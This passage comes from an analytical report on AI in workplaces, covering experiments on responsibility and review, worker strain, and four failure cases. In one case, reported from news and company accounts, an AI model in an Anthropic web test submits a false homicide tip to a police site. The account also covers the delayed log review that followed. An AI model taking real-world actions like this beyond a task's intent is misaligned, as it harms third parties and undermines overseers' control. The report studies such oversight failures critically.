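The strongest evidence on responsibility comes from an experiment in *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers first surveyed 1,261 managers in finance and human resources, 23% of whom said their organisation lists AI agents on a chart of its staff or workflow. The managers then had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing planted errors. Some read that they had used an AI tool to write the drafts, others that the author was ALEX-3, an AI employee they supervised, and others that it was Alex, a human employee they supervised.

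Describing the AI as an "employee" rather than a "tool" made no significant difference to any main outcome across all 813 managers in the analysis, but it did make a difference among those whose organisations already put AI agents on their organisation charts. The last column below is the average for the "AI tool" group plus the estimated effect of the "AI employee" description.

| Managers whose organisations list AI agents | AI tool | AI employee |
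|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of review, from 0 to 1 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Asked for another review | 50% | 72% |
| Responsibility they assigned to themselves | 51% | 42% |
| Responsibility they assigned to the AI | 19% | 27% |

The accuracy score combines the share of errors that managers found with the share of their corrections that were justified. Managers who requested another review earned money if they had missed more than half the errors and lost money otherwise. Some of them may therefore have known that they had checked badly. In a real office, a second reviewer might also assume that the first had read the document properly.

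If 23% of the 813 managers were in this subgroup, each description had only about 60 readers, so the result needs repeating. The descriptions also differed in familiarity as well as label. Managers had "recently started using" the tool, whereas ALEX-3 had worked for them for six months, which might have made them more trusting. But the human Alex had also been there for six months, and managers checked Alex's work no less accurately, so familiarity alone is unlikely to explain the result.

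Wiles told Dunham (2026), in *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, that every agent should have a human owner who answers for its mistakes. This is sensible, but the experiment didn't test it. An owner without the time or authority to check the agent would be a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for what they couldn't control.

### Hierarchy and heavier workloads

A tool that works well among equals can fail in a firm with a hierarchy. In *Opportunities and Barriers for AI Feedback on Meeting Inclusion in Socioorganizational Teams*, Houtti, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot called Emily to help people criticise each other's behaviour in meetings. After a meeting, Emily privately prompts each person for feedback and passes it on anonymously. Before the next meeting, it prompts the recipient to set a goal and recall a time when they fell short of it.

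In the laboratory, 28 people who already knew their teammates worked on puzzles in small groups. Every group met first without Emily's coaching and then with it. Twenty people gave feedback, and participants rated the second meeting better on four of five measures. Practice from the first meeting may explain part of the improvement.

Houtti and colleagues then tried Emily at a consulting firm with about 60 employees. Only four of ten participants gave any feedback, and one offered real criticism. Most participants used Emily to reflect on their own behaviour instead, and the meetings didn't measurably improve. Staff were rushing between meetings and found many of Emily's questions irrelevant to a quick check-in. Junior employees liked the idea of avoiding a confrontation with their boss, but senior ones thought people should learn to give criticism in person.

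Most of these meetings also had only two people, often a supervisor and a subordinate. Leaving out the name gives little protection when only one person could have made the complaint. A claims handler who wanted to report the software's mistakes might face the same problem if the boss had chosen it.

AI can also increase the amount of work people take on. For *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (Ranganathan and Ye, 2026), Ye spent eight months observing work at a US technology company with 200 employees and interviewed more than 40 of them. Ye told Counts, who writes for UC Berkeley's business school, that employees took on tasks that used to be someone else's, sent prompts during lunch and in the evening, and kept several AI processes running while they did other work.

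Nobody had told them to do this, and many found it exciting at first. Ye worries that managers come to expect the extra output, while constant switching and fewer breaks lead to worse judgement and more errors. The study covers one company and has no comparison group, so it can't show how common this is or how many errors it causes. It does suggest why workers can feel both more productive and more stretched, which a survey question about hours saved would miss.

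### Stress and fear of replacement

Evidence is mixed on whether AI makes workers fear for their jobs. Business Standard describes an analysis of company reports and millions of employee reviews in which job security was workers' biggest concern about AI, but people who review their employer online may be unhappier than their colleagues. In Yotzov and colleagues' study, employees expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%, while executives expected a fall.

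In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Krass reports that one manager told Wiles's team that putting AI on the organisation chart would make people feel easy to replace. Managers in the survey were more worried about their jobs if their leaders described AI as an employee or teammate. But in the experiment, reading about an AI employee had no detectable effect on that worry. A single description may be too little to change how someone feels about their job, or anxious managers may be more likely to notice when their leaders use such language.

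The Work AI Index also links AI use to strain. People who often did botsitting were 73% more likely to be looking for another job, and those who spent more time giving AI background information were more likely to feel worn out by it. Both findings are correlations, and people in badly run companies might want to leave anyway. Measuring stress before and after some offices adopt AI, and over the same period in offices that don't, would help separate the effect of AI from that of bad management.

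### Training, pace and the design of work

Employers often name a lack of training as an obstacle. Of the firms in Baslandze and colleagues' survey that hadn't invested in AI in 2025, 36% said their workforce wasn't trained to use it. According to Glean, 90% of workers at the organisations it calls "transformative" say they get enough AI training and support, compared with 52% elsewhere. This gap may exist because successful firms have more money for training, or because their staff view everything about them more favourably. Training also has limits, since doctors with 20 hours of instruction in AI still followed many of the errors planted in its output.

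A broader approach, sociotechnical work design, holds that an organisation should design its technology and jobs together. It began with research in coal mines in the 1950s, and Sharon Parker and colleagues have extended it to AI, according to UNSW BusinessThink. They recommend involving workers from the earliest planning, putting people with technical and social expertise on the same team, keeping human control, and continuing to adjust both the system and the jobs after launch.

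One example is software that predicts where crimes will happen. Police patrolled the places it picked and crime there fell. The software then rated those places as safe, so patrols left and crime returned. The developers didn't know how officers used the predictions, and officers were unaware that their patrols were changing the data.

This makes a good case for involving users, but BusinessThink describes the work as a framework and research agenda, and reports no test of whether firms that follow the framework do better. The nearest test among the field trials is Penda Health's rollout in Kenya, where the benefit grew after the company coached staff and sped up the software. That fits Parker's advice, though the trial couldn't isolate the effect of either change. The result also suggests that employers shouldn't judge a tool or cut staff in the first few weeks. No one has tested whether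 a slower rollout would have worked better from the start.

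## Accidents and failed deployments traced through the four stages

Some failures are documented closely enough to follow from start to finish. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates serious transport accidents in the United States. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) covers a self-driving Uber test car that killed a woman in Arizona. This is by far the best documented of four cases, which failed in different ways. In the others, a consultancy delivered a report with invented references, a bank cut call-centre jobs and then restored them, and an AI model sent police a false tip about a murder.

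### A test car with one operator

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's driving software hit Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed, and had been operating the car for about 19 minutes.

Uber originally put two people in each test car. One sat ready to take over while the other watched what the software was detecting and logged problems. In late 2017, Uber removed the second person and gave the logging to the operator behind the wheel. The Volvo's own emergency braking was also off whenever Uber's software was driving. If the software misjudged a pedestrian, only the operator could prevent a crash.

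| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 1.2 seconds | The software recognised that a collision was imminent |
| About 1 second | The operator looked back at the road |
| 0.2 seconds | The software sounded an alarm |

Herzberg was crossing outside a crosswalk, and Fortune (2019) quotes the NTSB's finding that the system's design made no allowance for jaywalkers. The software repeatedly changed its classification of her, so it never predicted that she would walk into the car's path. When it finally detected the danger, it waited another second before reacting. Uber had programmed this delay because false alarms could make the car brake unnecessarily.

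An alarm 0.2 seconds before impact is useless to a human driver, but an earlier one could have helped. The car was going about 44 miles an hour and was about 110 metres from Herzberg when its radar first detected her. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard can stop from that speed in roughly 57 metres. However, an alarm for every object the software couldn't classify would soon cause alert fatigue.

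Bus & Motorcoach News reports that the operator was looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving division had no safety manager and no formal safety plan.

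Uber's cameras could have shown that operators were using their phones, but managers rarely checked the footage, so an operator who looked away without consequence learned only that it was harmless. The NTSB found that removing the second operator made this weak oversight worse, presumably because a colleague in the next seat would have noticed the phone.

The NTSB also criticised Arizona's oversight of such tests. It later asked NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, to require safety self-assessments from companies testing these cars (NHTSA, 2020).

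Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and in 2020 they charged the operator with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser charge, and got three years of probation. She fits the idea of a moral crumple zone only in part, since she could have put the phone away. But she had no say in how many people sat in the car, how late the alarm sounded or whether anyone checked the footage.

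### Invented references in a government report

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte in December 2024 to review a computer system that automatically penalises jobseekers and provide independent assurance about it. According to *Deloitte to Repay Final Instalment Over AI Errors*, the report, dated 4 July 2025, contained academic references that didn't exist and an invented quotation attributed to a Federal Court ruling. Deloitte disclosed in a later version that it had used OpenAI's GPT-4o.

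Language models were known to invent references well before 2024, and lawyers had got into trouble for submitting them to courts. Using a model for this kind of work was still defensible if someone looked up every reference afterwards. Checking 150 references at three minutes each takes seven and a half hours, which is little work for a contract worth A$439,000.

Deloitte could have made that check before delivering the report, and the department could have made it before publishing. It isn't clear whether anyone at either organisation tried. The department may have reasonably assumed that an expensive independent reviewer had checked its own footnotes, but relying on that leaves only one check where there seem to be two.

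An outside academic, Christopher Rudge of the University of Sydney, identified more than a dozen references in the report that didn't exist. In emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, a journalist passes on a welfare academic's concerns about the report. One concern is a citation of a book on welfare and the rule of law, supposedly by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, with a publisher, a year and page numbers. That much detail suggests to most readers that somebody consulted the book, though a specialist is more likely to wonder why they have never heard of it.

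The *Australian Financial Review* published the story on 22 August, seven weeks after the date on the report. The Department of Finance then asked Deloitte about the references. A corrected version, dated 26 September, appeared on 3 October. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) describes "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes", while Region, a local news site, counted more than a dozen errors removed. The department replaced the report again on 3 February 2026 to make further corrections.

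Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee, according to Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* (2025). The department said the recommendations hadn't changed. That limits the damage, but it's a little worrying, because if a consultancy can delete a source without changing its conclusion, the conclusion probably never depended on that source.

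Disclosing the use of AI in July might have prevented much of this, because a department that knows a language model helped write a report has an obvious reason to check some of the footnotes before publishing.

### Job cuts based on the wrong number

In July 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI "voice bot" to answer calls. It reversed the decision in August. The bank had said the bot reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots*. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* reports that staff told the union calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones.

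Both accounts could be true. Suppose customers make 20,000 calls a week and the bot handles 2,000 of them. If calls then rise to 23,000 and the bot still handles 2,000, staff have to answer 21,000. That is 2,000 fewer than they would answer without the bot, but 1,000 more than before it arrived, so the bank needs more people.

The 2,000 calls look too few to justify the cuts in any case. If the 45 jobs were full-time, at 38 hours a week, they came to 1,710 hours, or 51 minutes per call. Even if staff spent only 60% of their time on the phone, each call would have had to last about half an hour. The bank may have counted other savings as well.

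The type of call the bot took also matters. A bank spokesman said in Cyber Daily's *CBA rolls back AI-related job cuts following union and worker backlash* (2025) that the bank was automating simple queries. These are usually short, so removing 10% of calls removes less than 10% of the work. There is hardly any public evidence about how customers interacted with the bot. Customers who gave up on it and rang again would have added to the number of calls, but nobody has shown that this happened.

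The bank apologised and said its first assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations", according to HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*. The bank admitted the mistake, but its statement doesn't settle how many calls there were. The union is a party to the dispute, so its account isn't neutral either. A proper measurement would have compared total staff hours on the phone before and after the bot was introduced, over a period long enough to allow for busy weeks.

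The bank had information about the extra work from the start, since someone was approving the overtime. This information affected the decision only after the union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, for refusing to share call figures. A call centre without a union might have taken much longer to correct the mistake, or never corrected it.

The bank could reverse its decision partly because it acted within weeks. It let the affected staff choose between keeping their jobs, moving to another role and leaving, as The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs* reports. If it had waited six months, many of them would probably have found other work, and the bank would have had to train replacements. The bank also began reviewing its internal processes, according to The Market Online.

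### A false tip found 72 days later

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model made up and performed example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The instructions prohibited logging in and making purchases, among other things, but Anthropic said they "did not rule out form submissions", according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*.

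Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, told the police on 7 October and met them the next day, according to the police timeline in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable". The warning came 81 days after the tip, and Anthropic didn't notice the tip for the first 72. The other nine days are harder to excuse in one respect, because the company already knew about the tip.

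The discovery came late largely because of where Anthropic looked first. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026) reports that the company began reviewing its models' activity logs in July. The review initially covered mainly cybersecurity tests that were supposed to have no internet access, and tests that used real websites were added only later. Anthropic runs its test tasks hundreds or thousands of times, so staff can't read every log immediately, but software could have searched the logs for submitted forms within a day.

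The police site's spam filter caught the tip, so it never reached investigators. If a detective had read it, found it odd and complained, that might have alerted Anthropic in July. The police haven't explained why the filter caught it. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the model left the name and contact fields blank. A more complete tip might have got through.

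Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and similar incidents as having had "minimal real-world impact". The police accept that the tip did not damage the investigation but still consider it serious. According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, they cited transparency when they announced the tip, shortly before Anthropic published its report.

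Anthropic stopped the test and added a validation step for future tests. It then cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards are reliable. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*, Anthropic also built tools to detect and block unsafe actions, which blocked every incident in the company's report.

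Cutting off access is the stronger measure because it works even if nobody has anticipated what a model might do. The result for the blocking tools is much less informative because Anthropic tested them on incidents it already knew about. But offline tests are a poorer guide to how a model will behave on real websites, where customers use it.

### Who could have stopped each failure

| Case | Action that could have stopped it | Who could have taken it |
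|---|---|---|
| Uber | Keep two people in the car, or check the camera footage | Uber's managers |
| Deloitte | Look up the references | Deloitte, or the department before publishing |
| Commonwealth Bank | Measure staff hours before cutting jobs | The bank's managers |
| Philadelphia tip | Block form submissions during the test | Anthropic's test designers |

These actions wouldn't all have worked equally well. Looking up the references would almost certainly have exposed the invented ones. A second person in the Uber car would have been less certain to help, since both people could have been looking away at once. But the operator would have found it harder to use a phone unnoticed. Measuring staff hours would have shown the bank that it still needed people, but only if it had waited long enough to see calls rise.

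Organisations could have taken every action in the table before any individual made the final mistake. That partly fits the claim that failures cascade from one stage to the next, but the order differs from Ahmed and colleagues' scheme, where adoption comes last. At Uber, weak safety management came first and led to the decision to use one operator. The bank decided to cut jobs before anyone had properly measured how the work was now divided.

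The cases also differ in who noticed the problem. An academic found Deloitte's errors and a union challenged the bank's figures. Both had knowledge that the decision makers lacked or ignored, and both could make themselves heard. Nobody outside Uber could have done the same, because people on the pavement couldn't see the operator's phone. An organisation has to arrange its own checks on work that, unlike a published document, outsiders can't see.

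This suggests three inexpensive precautions for the insurer, none of which depends on a tired claims handler noticing one bad file among hundreds. The insurer could have someone look up a sample of the facts in the software's summaries, count overtime hours before cutting any jobs, and search the software's logs every day for actions it was never meant to take.

### What case reports can establish

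A well-investigated case can prove that a certain kind of failure is possible. The 2018 crash showed that a paid operator, alone in a car with a camera pointing at them, may still fail to watch the road. Investigators can also find details that an experimenter would not think to include, such as a one-second pause in the braking software.

Cases can't establish how common a failure is, or even whether a supposed cause makes it more likely. Suppose newspapers report 12 companies that replaced staff with AI and then reversed course, and 8 of the 12 had cut jobs before measuring the AI's effect. Those stories don't show whether cutting early is riskier, because they leave out the companies that never reversed course. If 100 companies cut early and 400 measured first, 8% of the early cutters reversed course compared with 1% of the others, so cutting early looks riskier. If only 20 companies measured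 first, 20% of them reversed course, and cutting early looks safer.

Records of near misses would help to fill this gap. For every crash, operators may have looked at a phone thousands of times when the road happened to be empty. Uber's cameras could have recorded many of these occasions, and counting them would have helped the company measure the risk before anyone died. Companies seldom publish such counts. The false tip is close to a near miss, and the public knows about it because Anthropic told the police. A company that never searches its logs will have fewer incidents to report, so the number of published incidents depends partly on how honest companies are.

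Hindsight also distorts these judgements. Removing Uber's second operator looks reckless once people know that the car killed someone, but in late 2017 it may have looked like one of many reasonable savings. One way to be fairer is to ask what the decision makers could have known at the time. Deloitte could have known that language models invent references, and the bank had its own call figures. Uber could have known from decades of research that people are poor at monitoring machines. Anthropic would have had trouble predicting a false murder tip, but it could have predicted that a model allowed to act on random web pages might fill in a form.

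Hindsight also makes repairs look better than they are. Fortune reports that Uber told the NTSB its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. Uber's engineers knew which crash they had to prevent, just as Anthropic knew which incidents its blocking tools had to catch. A better test would use situations the engineers had never seen.

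The quality of the evidence also varies a lot between the four cases. The NTSB is independent and could examine the car's data and the video of the operator. Accounts of the bank's job cuts come mostly from the two sides of a labour dispute, and most of what is known about the false tip comes from the company that caused it and the police who received it. In those two cases, the dates and admissions are fairly reliable, but the explanations of why things went wrong are less so.
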